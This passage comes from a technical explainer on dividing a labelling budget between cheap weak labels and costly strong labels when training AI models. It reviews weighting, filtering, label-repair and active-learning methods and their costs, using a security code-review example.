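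where w is between 0 and 1. This is weighted empirical risk minimization. Pooling all the labels and treating them equally is the special case in which w equals the weak share of the labels. With 100 strong labels and 10,000 weak ones, pooling gives w = 0.99, however bad the weak labels are.

The next table applies the researchers' formulas to estimating one number from 100 strong labels plus some weak ones. As in the two-estimate model, both kinds of label have a standard deviation of 1, and the weak ones also have a systematic error b. The figures are expected squared errors.

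| Weak labels added | Pooled, b = 0.1 | Best weight, b = 0.1 | Pooled, b = 0.2 | Best weight, b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 100 | 0.0075 | 0.0067 | 0.0150 | 0.0083 |
| 1,000 | 0.0092 | 0.0052 | 0.0340 | 0.0080 |
| 10,000 | 0.0099 | 0.0050 | 0.0393 | 0.0080 |

With the smaller bias (b = 0.1), pooling helps at first, but the benefit disappears as the weak labels come to far outnumber the strong ones. With the larger bias (b = 0.2), pooling even 100 weak labels does harm. With the best weight, weak labels help in every case. For 10,000 weak labels, that weight is about 0.50 with the smaller bias and 0.20 with the larger, compared with 0.99 under pooling.

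A real buyer doesn't know b. Jain and colleagues propose a scaling law that estimates the best weight from a few training runs:

excess error = w²·B + [w²·(W − B)^(1/γ) + (1 − w)²·S^(1/γ)]^γ

Excess error is the error above the level that unlimited strong labels would reach. S is the excess error of a student trained only on the strong labels, and W is that of a student trained only on the weak ones. B is the part of W that would remain with unlimited weak labels. Excess error is proportional to the number of strong labels raised to the power −γ, so a larger γ means strong labels reduce it faster. The formula equals S when w is 0 and W when w is 1, so it predicts the excess error for values in between.

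If γ is 1, the best weight is S/(S + W) and the excess error is S·W/(S + W). Suppose strong labels alone leave an excess error of 6 percentage points and weak labels alone leave 12. The best weight is then 1/3, and the predicted excess is 4 points. If B is 10 points, even an unlimited supply of weak labels would reduce the excess only to 3.75 points, so the buyer already has nearly enough of them.

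A buyer can use the law as follows:

1. Train students on different amounts of strong data alone and fit a curve to their errors. This gives S, γ and the lowest reachable error.
2. Train students on different amounts of weak data alone, and score them against strong labels. This gives W and B. A relatively small sample is enough for this step.
3. For each possible number of weak labels, find the weight that minimises the formula.
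4. Buy the number of weak labels that reaches the target error, and train with the weight from step 3.

With a fixed budget, the buyer could use the law to estimate the best split by repeating step 3 for every affordable combination of weak and strong labels and choosing the one with the lowest predicted error. The researchers didn't set prices or test this use.

They tested the law on film reviews, photographs, cancer patients' survival and simulated data, and it predicted the error well for most mixtures. On film reviews, adding surrogate data could make pooled training worse, but training with the best weight kept improving. One simulation closely resembled weak labelling, because the two datasets had the same kind of inputs and differed only in the rule that produced the labels. Suitably weighted surrogate data reduced the error there even when its rule was unrelated to the true one.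 The law always gives weak labels some weight, as the two-estimate model does, but the limit that Ben-David and colleagues proved does not.

Fitting the law takes a lot of strong labels. For film reviews, the researchers had 25,000 correctly labelled reviews for training, 10,000 for validation and 15,000 for testing. A buyer with a few hundred would get a much less reliable curve. It is simpler to train with several values of w and keep the one that does best on held-out strong labels. In the researchers' tests, this method came close to the best possible weight. Their student models were also small (the largest was a nine-layer image network), so the law still needs testing on a fine-tuned language model.

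### Separate weights for examples and annotators

A single weight for all the weak labels ignores the fact that some are better than others. The fidelity-weighted method of Dehghani and colleagues is an early way of giving each example its own weight:

1. The student trains on the weak labels.
2. A Gaussian process, a model that also estimates its own uncertainty, trains on the strong labels. It takes the student's internal features as input. It then produces a new label for every example, with an uncertainty u.
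3. The student trains on the new labels, but multiplies the size of each training step by e^(−βu). The setting β controls how much the uncertainty matters, and a value of 1 worked best.

With β at 1, an example with an uncertainty of 0.1 gets 90% of a normal step, and one with an uncertainty of 2 gets 14%. On the Robust04 search data, relabelling and weighting together raised the score from 0.281 for plain sequential training to 0.312. Relabelling alone gave 0.298, so each contributed about half of the gain.

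The method reuses the strong labels the student would have trained on anyway. Public search datasets at the time had only about 250 queries with human relevance judgements. The method did badly when there were very few weak labels, because the Gaussian process relies on the features the student learns from them.

If several people supply the weak labels, the buyer can weight the people instead. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, assume that annotator i either gives an answer drawn from the student's own predictions, with probability e_i, or guesses at random. The probability of the label y is then

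e_i·p(y) + (1 − e_i)/K

where p(y) is the student's probability for y and K is the number of possible answers. Training adjusts every e_i along with the student's own parameters, so labels from an annotator with a low e_i have little effect. The method needs to know who wrote each label, but it uses no strong labels at all.

On three datasets with real crowd labels and only one label per example, it scored 2.8 to 7.7 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning. These conditions favoured the method, because Ghiasvand and colleagues had kept only the annotators who agreed most and least with the correct labels. On a fourth dataset, where trained raters were all about equally good, the gain was at most 0.4 points.

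The method helped less when errors were systematic. In simulations with one reliable annotator and two very unreliable ones, the largest model gained an average of 17 points when the errors were random and 5 when they followed a pattern. The method also has trouble with yes-or-no questions, because a careless annotator's guesses are often right. On a task with two possible answers, it gave an annotator who was right 90% of the time an e of only 0.28. Nor can it detect errors that all the annotators share. If every contractor misses flaws that span two files, none will look less reliable than the others.

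### Discarding doubtful weak labels

A weight of zero removes a label altogether. In *Trust Functions*, researchers at Johns Hopkins University train a filter that decides which weak labels to keep:

1. The weak supervisor answers questions for which correct answers are available. The researchers record its internal activations at the last token, the final piece of text in its answer, and whether the answer was right.
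2. A small neural network learns to predict from these activations whether an answer is right. Its output, between 0 and 1, is the trust score.
3. The weak supervisor labels the questions for the new task, and the network scores each label.
4. The student trains on the labels with the highest scores.

The filter adds little computation, because the supervisor already computes the activations when it labels the examples. The next table shows the accuracy of some of the largest students. The supervisors had 0.6 to 1 billion parameters, and all three columns use the same number of training examples.

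| Student and task | Unfiltered weak labels | Filtered weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, multiple-choice questions | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| OLMo 2 13B, multiple-choice questions | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3 14B, chess puzzles | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| OLMo 2 13B, chess puzzles | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

On the multiple-choice questions, filtered weak labels were significantly better than correct labels for one of the eight students, significantly worse for two and not significantly different for five. The benefit of filtering varied a lot. The Qwen student scored 79.4% without training and 86.0% with unfiltered labels from a supervisor that was right about half the time, and filtering added only one more point.

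Weak labels beat correct ones at chess mostly because of which puzzles the filter kept. When the researchers labelled the same puzzles with the correct moves, the student scored 43.6%, almost as high as with the weak labels. The filter favoured easier puzzles, but a random selection of the same difficulty didn't help this student. Someone buying strong labels could use the same filter to choose puzzles, so the 39.9% is not the best that correct labels can do.

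The filter also needs many correct labels that the comparison leaves out. For the multiple-choice tasks, it trained on about 100,000 labelled questions from MMLU, while each student trained on at most 2,000 examples. At $1 per correct label, the filter's labels would cost about $100,000 and the student's at most $2,000. The comparison matches only the number of examples used to train the student, so it also omits the correct labels that the researchers used to decide how many weak labels to keep.

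They justify this by pointing out that many labels already exist for well-studied tasks, and that the filter can transfer to new tasks. It transferred well from MMLU to other multiple-choice tests, with an average AUROC of 0.92. But a filter trained on chess had an AUROC of only 0.56 on multiple-choice questions, close to the 0.5 of random guessing. A security buyer would therefore probably need a large set of solved code-review questions in the same format.

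A filter trained on fewer labels may be good enough. On chess, the filter's AUROC was 0.76 with 100 labelled puzzles, 0.84 with 1,000, 0.89 with 10,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. But this test measured only how well the filter ranked the labels, so it doesn't show how a student would do with a filter trained on fewer puzzles.

Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, filter by what the student knows instead of what the supervisor knows:

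1. The student answers questions from another dataset with correct labels, and learns to predict whether its own answer is right.
2. On the new task, if the student puts the chance that it knows the answer above 80%, its own answer becomes the training label.
3. For the remaining questions, the student uses the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

For example, if the student already recognises an unchecked input reliably, it keeps its own verdict and ignores the contractor's. The researchers used a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters to supervise one with 14 billion. They used ARC, a set of science exam questions, to teach the student to recognise what it knows. In a control, the student learned the same skill from ARC but still trained on all the weak labels.

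| Task | Weak labels only | With ARC, no selection | With ARC, selective | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 88.1% | 90.0% | 90.6% | 93.4% |
| BoolQ | 80.9% | 82.6% | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| CosmosQA | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.9% | 89.7% |

The full method gained 2.5 points on average over ordinary weak training, but the control gained 1.5. About 60% of the improvement therefore came from giving the student extra correct labels, which the other methods in the comparison didn't have. Lang and colleagues don't count these labels as a cost or test what the student would have gained from the same number of correct labels on the task itself.

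The student's ability to predict its own success also transferred unevenly. After training on ARC, it predicted its success on SciQ with an AUROC of 0.89, but on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K its AUROC was 0.48, no better than chance. Even with correct labels from GSM8K, it reached only 0.69.

Filters also tend to remove difficult questions. In the mathematics experiments in *Trust Functions*, the easiest group made up 12% of the available problems but 57% of those the filter kept with the smallest supervisor. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, warn that removing wrong labels can leave a poorer set of questions, so the student does badly on hard ones. They improve the questions as well as the labels, and on two mathematics benchmarks some of their students recovered the whole gap between training on weak labels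 and training on correct ones. In security reviews, a filter could easily discard most of the flaws that span several files, because those are the ones the supervisor gets wrong.

### Repairing weak labels

Another option is to replace bad labels with better ones. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) does this for demonstrations, which are complete written answers for the student to imitate. Developers normally train a model on demonstrations first, then adjust it using people's judgements of which of two model answers is better. A common method for this second stage is direct preference optimization (DPO).

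Iterative label refinement spends the comparisons on the demonstrations instead:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves.
2. Train one copy of the student on each half.
3. Have each copy write new answers for the half it didn't train on, so that it can't simply repeat the mistakes it has memorised.
4. Ask the weak supervisor to compare each new answer with the existing one.
5. Replace the existing answer if the supervisor prefers the new one, up to a limit of 10% or 15% of the dataset per round. If there are too many replacements, make the ones the supervisor is most confident about.

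The original pretrained model then trains from scratch on the repaired dataset, and the process repeats.

The researchers first simulated unreliable supervision with small models. On GSM8K, a model with 2 billion parameters supplied both the demonstrations and the comparisons for one with 7 billion:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
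| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

Three versions of DPO designed for noisy comparisons scored at most 36.0%. Refinement also beat DPO in the other three simulated settings, which covered database code, safe instruction-following, and mathematics with larger models.

Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to a conflict within DPO. If the comparisons are unreliable, the model has to stay close to its starting point or it will learn their errors. But that starting point already has errors learned from the demonstrations, and removing them takes a large change. Refinement avoids this conflict because each round starts again from the pretrained model. Comparisons are still necessary. Accuracy fell on every task when the researchers replaced demonstrations without collecting any comparisons. When both demonstrations and comparisons were reliable, DPO worked well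 and refinement was unnecessary.

They then repeated the experiment with online workers, who wrote 1,000 demonstrations, at one to two minutes each, and made 1,000 comparisons per method per round, at 30 to 60 seconds each. The student was Llama 3 70B, and GPT-4o judged its answers. Over two rounds, refinement improved the student steadily. DPO either improved it slowly or improved it quickly and then stalled, depending on how closely the student had to stay to its starting point. One worker had described a random forest as an unmapped woodland, and another replaced that description with the student's explanation of the machine learning method.

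The comparisons were probably fairly reliable even under time pressure. The researchers say the results most resembled their simulations with bad demonstrations and good comparisons. A better test would use tasks that people find hard to judge even with plenty of time.

In the human study, the repaired dataset contained no strong labels, but the repairs still cost money. The 1,000 comparisons in a round took about 8 to 17 hours, half as long as writing all the demonstrations. A 10% limit allowed at most 100 answers to be replaced, so each repair took at least 5 to 10 minutes of work. In that time, a worker could have written one answer much more carefully, or about five more at the original speed. The study didn't test either alternative. The researchers also needed a trusted way of scoring the student to choose the limit, since they tried three values and kept the best.

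An expert could make the comparisons instead of writing new answers. In the simulations, accurate comparisons raised the accuracy of the demonstrations close to, and sometimes above, that of a student trained on correct answers. If checking an answer is much quicker than writing one, this could be a good use of an expert's time.

### Which methods change the best split

None of these studies set prices and searched for the best split, so their effect on it has to come from a model. In the two-estimate model with a scatter of 1 for both kinds of label, the best purchase of weak labels saves the buyer

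(1 − 1/√k)² / b²

strong labels, after paying for the weak ones. Here k is again the cost ratio. With k = 10 and b = 0.1, this gives the 47 strong labels of the earlier example. A method changes the best split if it changes the bias that reaches the student, the scatter of the weak labels or the price of a usable weak label.

Filtering lowers the bias but raises the price of each usable label. In one chess test, a filter set to hold the error rate below 10% kept only 16% of the labels, so each usable label cost about six times as much. Suppose a filter like this halves the bias b to 0.05 and leaves the scatter unchanged. If weak labels cost a tenth as much as strong ones, k falls from 10 to 1.6 and the saving falls from 47 strong labels to 18, so the filter isn't worth using. If weak labels cost a hundredth as much, k falls from 100 to 16, but the saving rises from 81 strong labels to about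 225. With strong labels at $1, the best amount to spend on weak labels then rises from $9 to $75.

Even in the second case, the filter saves only about 144 more strong labels, while training it might take 1,000 or more. A filter that also removed random errors would save more, but a filter is mainly worth using when suitable labels already exist or when it can serve many tasks.

Choosing the right weight also shifts the best split towards weak labels, because they become harmful sooner when the two kinds are pooled. Weighting annotators by expertise should do the same if their quality varies, without using extra strong labels. Selective training could shift the split towards strong labels, because if the student first identifies the questions it can already answer, the buyer doesn't have to pay for weak labels on them. With label refinement, the buyer also pays for comparisons, so the best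 split between weak and strong labels depends on how much money is left.

By contrast, the order of training made too little difference in the 2017 tests to be a reason for buying a different mix of labels. Fidelity weighting raised accuracy with the labels the researchers already had, but they didn't test whether it would have worked better with a different mix.

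## Which examples should get a strong label?

Most of the methods so far give strong labels to random examples. A strong label helps more where the weak label is wrong, so finding those examples reduces the number of strong labels needed and changes the best split of the budget.

Suppose a buyer has 10,000 pieces of code to label. Weak labels cost 10 cents each and are 90% accurate, so about 1,000 would be wrong. Strong labels cost $1 each. If 800 of the mistakes fall in one tenth of the code, and the buyer knows which tenth, then using 1,000 strong labels there and 9,000 weak labels elsewhere leaves 200 mistakes and costs $1,900. If the buyer instead chose examples for strong labels at random, they would need 8,000 strong labels and 2,000 weak ones to get down to 200 mistakes, which would cost $8,200. Weak labels account for 47% of the spending in the first plan and 2% in the second.

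### Predicting where the two labels differ

A real buyer has to work out which tenth it is. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2015), in *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers*, train a second model for this purpose. Their example is medical images, which a physician can label at a high price or a resident at a low one. The method works as follows:

1. The learner keeps track of all the classifiers that could still be the best one, given the labels so far. If they all agree on a new example, it uses their answer and buys nothing.
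2. If they disagree, the second model, called the difference classifier, predicts whether the weak and strong labels would differ on this example.
3. If it predicts a difference, the learner buys a strong label. Otherwise it buys a weak one.
4. The learner rules out more classifiers, halves its target error, trains a new difference classifier and repeats the process.

A false alarm from the difference classifier wastes one strong label, but a missed difference does more harm because it puts a systematic error into the training data. Zhang and Chaudhuri therefore strictly limit missed differences and minimise the number of strong labels within that limit.

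Training the difference classifier also costs money, because it needs random examples with both kinds of label. Zhang and Chaudhuri reduce this cost by training it only on examples where the remaining classifiers disagree. If they disagree on 10% of the examples, the difference classifier needs roughly a tenth as many labels.

One of their examples shows how much the method can save. The classifiers are flat boundaries through the centre of a ball in d dimensions, and the examples are spread evenly over the ball. The best classifier has an error rate of ν, and the buyer will accept an error rate up to ε higher. The difference classifier misses nothing and flags a share g of all examples. Without constants and logarithmic factors, the numbers of strong labels are

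strong labels alone: d^1.5·(1 + ν²/ε²)

with weak labels: d·max(g/ν, 1)·(1 + ν²/ε²) + d^1.5·(1 + ν/ε)

The last term is the cost of training the difference classifier, which shrinks relative to the rest as ε falls. The rest is smaller than the first formula by a factor of √d / max(g/ν, 1). With d = 100 and ν = 5%, the buyer saves about 90% of the strong labels if the difference classifier flags at most 5% of the examples, half if it flags 25%, and none if it flags 50%. These figures treat weak labels as free.

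The saving disappears when the difference classifier has to flag nearly every example on which the remaining classifiers disagree. This happens if the weak labels are wrong near the boundary between the two classes, because the learner needs its later labels there. For example, if a resident is reliable except on borderline images, the physician is spared a lot of labelling at first but has to do almost all of it later.

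Zhang and Chaudhuri add that their method isn't well suited to random errors, which have no pattern for the difference classifier to learn. Systematic errors are worse than random ones when strong labels go to random examples, but systematic errors in a recognisable part of the data are the easiest kind to correct with targeted strong labels.

### Which comparisons should people judge?

Developers buy preference labels in bulk, and a language model can supply them cheaply, so several groups have tried to send only some comparisons to people. Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, built a system called HyPER that chooses a mixture of human and machine labels. It doesn't estimate whether each label is wrong. It predicts how good a reward model would be after training on a given mixture. Miranda (2024), in *Hybrid preferences*, a post for the research institute Ai2, explains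 the steps:

1. The researchers collect labels from both crowdworkers and GPT-4 for more than 10,000 comparisons. They call this dataset MultiPref.
2. They train reward models on different mixtures of the two and score each one on RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model prefers the better reply.
3. They fit a quadratic regression, the performance-prediction model. It predicts the score from the number of human-labelled comparisons of each type, such as those with long prompts or with two similar replies.
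4. They simulate many new mixtures and keep the one with the highest predicted score, without training a reward model on each.

Reward models trained on the chosen mixtures scored 7% to 13% higher on RewardBench than those trained on human or machine labels alone. On MultiPref, a mixture with human labels for about 37% of the comparisons beat the all-human version. The method also worked on other preference datasets. On other benchmarks, where the reward model picked the best of several replies, the gain was 2% to 3%. This smaller gain is probably a better estimate of the benefit, because HyPER picks its mixtures by their predicted score on RewardBench.

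Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or moderate safety concern. Miranda suggests that simple prompts don't need a human label, while the most complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for the model. If so, a crowdworker's answer to a very complex prompt isn't really a strong label, which would also help explain why the all-human dataset did worse than a mixture.

The 37% figure leaves out the large cost of human labels for all of MultiPref, which the researchers bought to train the performance-prediction model. A buyer saves money only by reusing the trained model on new data.

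Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for individual wrong labels:

1. GPT-4o labels every comparison, and a reward model trains on these labels.
2. For each comparison, the researchers take the reward model's score for the reply that GPT-4o chose and subtract its score for the reply that GPT-4o rejected. They rank the comparisons by this difference.
3. A large positive difference means that the label fits the pattern in the rest of the data. A strongly negative one means that it contradicts the pattern, so the method flips the most negative labels automatically. People label the comparisons just above those in the ranking.
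4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times, together with the machine labels that fit the pattern best. The process then repeats.

With human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF, a set of chatbot comparisons, the reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. With human labels for 7% of TL;DR, a set of summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. The researchers ran the method on a random quarter of each dataset, so people judged about a quarter of the comparisons in that sample. The researchers then used the final reward model to label the other three-quarters of each dataset.

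They then trained language models on the labels. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred each model's answers to those of a model without preference training.

| Labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on random comparisons | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on targeted comparisons | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

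The targeted labels did better than the same number of random ones, and better than a full set of human labels. The researchers attribute the second result to noise in the human labels, and their method filters out some of that noise.

Choosing the right comparisons was only part of the method. In a separate test on HH-RLHF, the full method reached 87.7% after five rounds. Without repeating the human labels or discarding doubtful machine labels, it reached 75.8%, almost the same as the 75.7% it reached with no human labels, so a few well-chosen strong labels can easily have little effect among thousands of weak ones. The random baseline seems to have kept all the remaining GPT-4o labels, so the comparison in the table also measures the effect of filtering and weighting.

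### Calling a costly judge only when needed

The strong labeller can also be a machine. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) combine a fast 8-billion-parameter reward model with DeepSeek-R1, a much slower model that reasons before it answers. The reward model judges each pair of replies and produces an uncertainty score. If the score is above a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 judges the pair instead.

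The score measures how far the pair is from the reward model's training data. The researchers could have used how close the decision was instead, but a decision can be close because the two replies are equally good, in which case a better judge won't help much. A pair unlike the training data is more likely to have a clear answer that the reward model hasn't learned to predict.

The next table shows accuracy on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a harder test. Random and uncertainty-based selection send the same number of pairs to the judge.

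| Test and share of pairs sent | No judge | Random pairs | Uncertain pairs | Judge on every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 9.2% | 87.3% | 87.5% | 89.2% | 92.3% |
| RewardBench, 42.5% | 87.3% | 89.1% | 91.6% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench, 26.7% | 68.0% | 73.5% | 76.6% | 88.1% |
| RM-Bench, 44.1% | 68.0% | 77.1% | 81.9% | 88.1% |

Uncertain pairs took longer to judge. Sending 24% of RewardBench to DeepSeek-R1 added 433 seconds to the running time when the pairs were uncertain, about 70% more than the 254 seconds for random pairs. Targeting uncertain pairs still gave a better result in less time, reaching 89.2% in 245 seconds overall, while random selection needed 361 seconds to reach 88.2%. An engineer paid by the hour would probably also cost more per label on difficult code, so a buyer who plans to target strong labels should budget for a higher ratio of strong to weak label cost.

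The benefit was smaller in the chatbots trained on these rewards. On Arena-Hard, a set of demanding prompts, the win rate was 28.1% without the judge, 28.5% when it judged about 18% of pairs, chosen at random, and 29.8% when it judged a similar share, chosen because they were uncertain.

### Easy or hard examples?

Since hard examples cost more to label, a buyer could get correct labels for easy examples and rely on the student to generalise to hard ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions ranging from primary-school science to university physics. Its measures of difficulty included school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. The main student was Llama 2 70B.

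They trained it on either easy or hard questions, tested it on hard ones, and calculated

supervision gap recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

where each term is accuracy on the hard questions after that kind of training. If the untrained model scores 50%, training on hard questions raises this to 60% and training on easy ones raises it to 58%, the result is 80%. With about ten examples in the prompt, the student recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap across the different measures of difficulty. Hase and colleagues think that a few easy examples elicit what the model already knows, including what it knows about harder questions.

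They then ran two tests, each assuming a different disadvantage of hard examples. In the first, a hard label cost twice as much as an easy one. They trained linear probes on 10 to 320 examples and compared them at equal cost, such as 20 hard labels against 40 easy ones. Easy labels gave higher accuracy on hard questions more often than not.

In the second test, hard labels were wrong twice as often as easy ones. Easy labels did better on university science questions once 10% of easy labels and 20% of hard labels were wrong. The gaps in error rate and cost could both be much larger for security code. If a simple flaw takes five minutes to confirm and a complicated one takes two hours, the complicated one costs 24 times as much to label.

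These results depend on how much harder the hard examples are than the easy ones. On a test of university questions, the student recovered 74% of the gap after seeing eighth-grade questions and 57% after seeing third-grade ones. Scoring the test also required reliable answers to the hard questions, and some of those questions may have been in the model's pretraining data.

In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found much less transfer in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used the published results of thousands of language models to estimate how hard each question in six benchmarks was, then split each benchmark into ten difficulty levels. They trained a model on one level at a time and tested it on the other nine. Training helped most at neighbouring levels. The gain shrank at more distant levels, where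 the model sometimes did worse than before training. Training on the hardest questions didn't reliably help with easy ones.

Hase and colleagues compared easy training with hard training, while Kordi and colleagues mostly compared training with no training. The newer models had also already learned to follow instructions, so a small training set had less left to elicit. On ARC, which both studies used, the newer models gained almost nothing from training at any difficulty level. Kordi and colleagues didn't price the labels, so their results don't show whether easy labels would still be the better choice at half the cost of hard ones.

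They also compared measures of difficulty and found that the questions that were hard for people were often not the ones that were hard for models. The strongest correlation with difficulty for models was 0.56, for answer length in one set of mathematics problems. In the same set, the number of reasoning steps had a correlation of −0.08. The price of a label depends on how hard the example is for people, so the most expensive labels aren't necessarily the ones the student learns most from.

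The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) also concludes that models trained mostly on easy examples do poorly on harder ones, and that adding difficult examples at key stages can help considerably. A buyer could sensibly spend most of the expert's time on examples that are quick to label, and some on each harder type that matters.

### Choosing between sources of examples

A buyer may also have several sources of unlabelled examples but not enough money to use them all. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) recommend the source with the highest overlap density, which is the share of examples that contain both an easy and a hard signal. In the experiments by Oh and colleagues, the student learned to outperform its supervisor from these examples.

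Shin and colleagues can't directly observe which signals an example contains, so they estimate this in two steps. First, they assume that the supervisor has low confidence on examples with only a hard signal, and set its low-confidence examples apart. Then they compare the internal features of the remaining examples with those of the low-confidence group. A remaining example that closely resembles one in that group probably contains both an easy and a hard signal, so they count it as an overlap.

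To find the best source, they take a small sample from each, then repeatedly sample from the source with the highest value of

estimated overlap density + √(2·ln T / n)

where T is the total number of rounds and n is the number of times they have sampled that source. The second term favours sources that they have rarely tried. With 50 rounds, a source with an estimated density of 0.40 after 20 samples scores 1.03, and one with an estimate of 0.25 after 10 samples scores 1.13. The next sample comes from the second source, because its estimate is less certain.

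In their experiments, students outperformed their supervisors more often when the overlap density was high, and choosing sources this way made better use of the weakly labelled data. The method selects examples for weak labels, but it also suggests using strong labels on examples with only a hard signal. These examples get poor weak labels and the student learns little from them, so strong labels are more useful there than on overlap examples, which the supervisor already labels well.

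### When the weak label is confidently wrong

All these methods have trouble with the one-file security rule. A student trained on many of the rule's labels will be confident that code with a two-file flaw is safe, so uncertainty sampling would send the engineer other code. A score that measures distance from the training data would also select other code, because the flawed code is familiar and only its labels are wrong.

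The method in *RLTHF* could make matters worse. If GPT-4o makes the same mistake throughout the data, the reward model will learn that mistake. The wrong labels will then get large positive differences and go into the next training set, while the few correct ones will look like errors and may be flipped. *RLTHF* does have people check a sample from the confident region, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data and is meant to detect broad disagreement. Similarly, the overlap method would classify two-file flaws as easy, because it expects low confidence on examples that the supervisor can't judge.

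RM-Bench gives some idea of the size of this problem. Its hard pairs test whether a reward model can judge content without being misled by style. On these pairs, the 8-billion-parameter model was right only 44.9% of the time, worse than guessing, so many of its errors are systematic. DeepSeek-R1 was right 78.9% of the time. The next table, calculated from the researchers' accuracy figures, shows how much of the judge's advantage they obtained by sending it 44% of all pairs.

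| Type of pair | Random selection | Uncertain selection |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 56% | 94% |
| Normal | 48% | 77% |
| Hard | 42% | 60% |

Choosing pairs by uncertainty helped on every type, but it helped least on the hard pairs, which had the most room for improvement. When only 2% of all pairs went to the judge, it gave no advantage on the hard pairs, where accuracy was 45.5%, compared with 45.6% for random selection.

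One possible remedy is to estimate uncertainty with something other than the labeller. In *ACT as Human* (2025), a second model estimates the probability that each machine label is wrong, and people correct likely errors until the budget runs out. This can catch a confident mistake if the second model doesn't make the same one. Goel and colleagues found that capable models increasingly make similar mistakes, so a second model is useful mainly if it differs from the first.

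Zhang and Chaudhuri's method is less exposed to this problem because their difference classifier learns from random examples that have both labels and doesn't use the weak labeller's confidence. It can detect a kind of image that the resident labels confidently but wrongly, provided that the sample includes enough images of that kind.

### Targeted against random selection

Targeting is often only slightly better than random selection, as Mallen and Belrose found at most budgets. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports little or no benefit from targeting comparisons for online DPO, in which a model keeps generating new pairs of answers during training. Its explanation is that modern models start with a lot of relevant knowledge and generate such varied answers that a random choice is already informative. The paper tested only one selection method, on fairly small models.

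*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares targeting human labels with buying more weak labels, for detecting hate speech in German TikTok comments. With human labels, choosing uncertain comments instead of random ones raised F1 by 0.2 to 2.6 points, depending on the student model. The 530 human labels chosen this way cost $44, while about 25,000 labels from a language model cost $29. The language model's labels gave an F1 4.8 to 6.8 points higher for three of the four students and about the same for the fourth, so better selection didn't make up for having far fewer labels.

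Targeting helps most when the errors are concentrated. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), which studies expert checks of existing labels, finds that prioritising some groups of examples helps more when uncertainty differs more between groups. If the weak labels in the opening example had been wrong 10% of the time in every part of the code, no part would have been a better target than another.

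*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) tested three ways of choosing texts for human labelling: at random, by the language model's lowest stated confidence, and with a model that predicts labelling errors. It checked whether a statistical analysis of the labels reached the right conclusion, using 37 social science tasks. The choice of texts mattered little compared with how the analysis used the labels. Mistakes by several of the language models did more damage to the conclusions than random mistakes would have at the same overall accuracy, which again points to systematic errors.

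Some of the strong labels should therefore go to random examples, including ones that look safe. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that concentrating checks on low-confidence answers leaves too few checks to find the errors among confident ones. One correction method in *Large Language Model Hacking* works even if the machine labels are heavily biased, but only if every example has a known, non-zero chance of getting a human label. Labelling only the least confident examples breaks that condition. The error-predicting method avoids the problem by choosing 10% of its sample uniformly at random.

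Random checks also protect against errors that all the weak labellers share. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a case where every machine judge failed on the same 8% of the examples. The estimates remained valid because they relied on randomised human checks. The judges' accuracy affected only how many human labels the method needed.

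Choosing some of the examples at random means fewer corrections in the short run. Suppose that out of 10,000 weak labels, 1,000 are uncertain and 40% of these are wrong, while the other 9,000 are confident and 5% of these are wrong. The buyer can afford 500 strong labels. Using them all on uncertain examples corrects about 200 mistakes but reveals nothing about the 450 mistakes among the confident labels, which are more than half of the total. Moving 100 of the strong labels to random confident examples reduces the number of corrections to about 165. About five of those 100 examples will have wrong weak labels, and each represents roughly 90 mistakes among the confident labels. If all five involve flaws that span two files, the buyer knows to send the engineer more code where such flaws could occur.

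## How many strong labels should be kept for checking?

A buyer who trains on every strong label has none left for deciding when to stop training, choosing settings such as the learning rate, or measuring the finished student's accuracy. Li and Cai showed that strong labels can also be used to weight several weak supervisors. A few dozen strong labels can be enough to choose a stopping point, but measuring accuracy to within a couple of percentage points takes hundreds.

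### Checking with weak labels

A buyer could save money by checking students against weak labels instead of strong ones. Suppose the weak labels are 90% accurate and the buyer scores each student by how often it agrees with them. The last column assumes that the labels come from the one-file security rule and that the student's only mistakes are those it copied from the rule.

| Student's true accuracy | Agreement if label errors are random | Agreement if the student copies the rule's errors |
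|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 95% | 86% | 95% |
| 90% | 82% | 100% |

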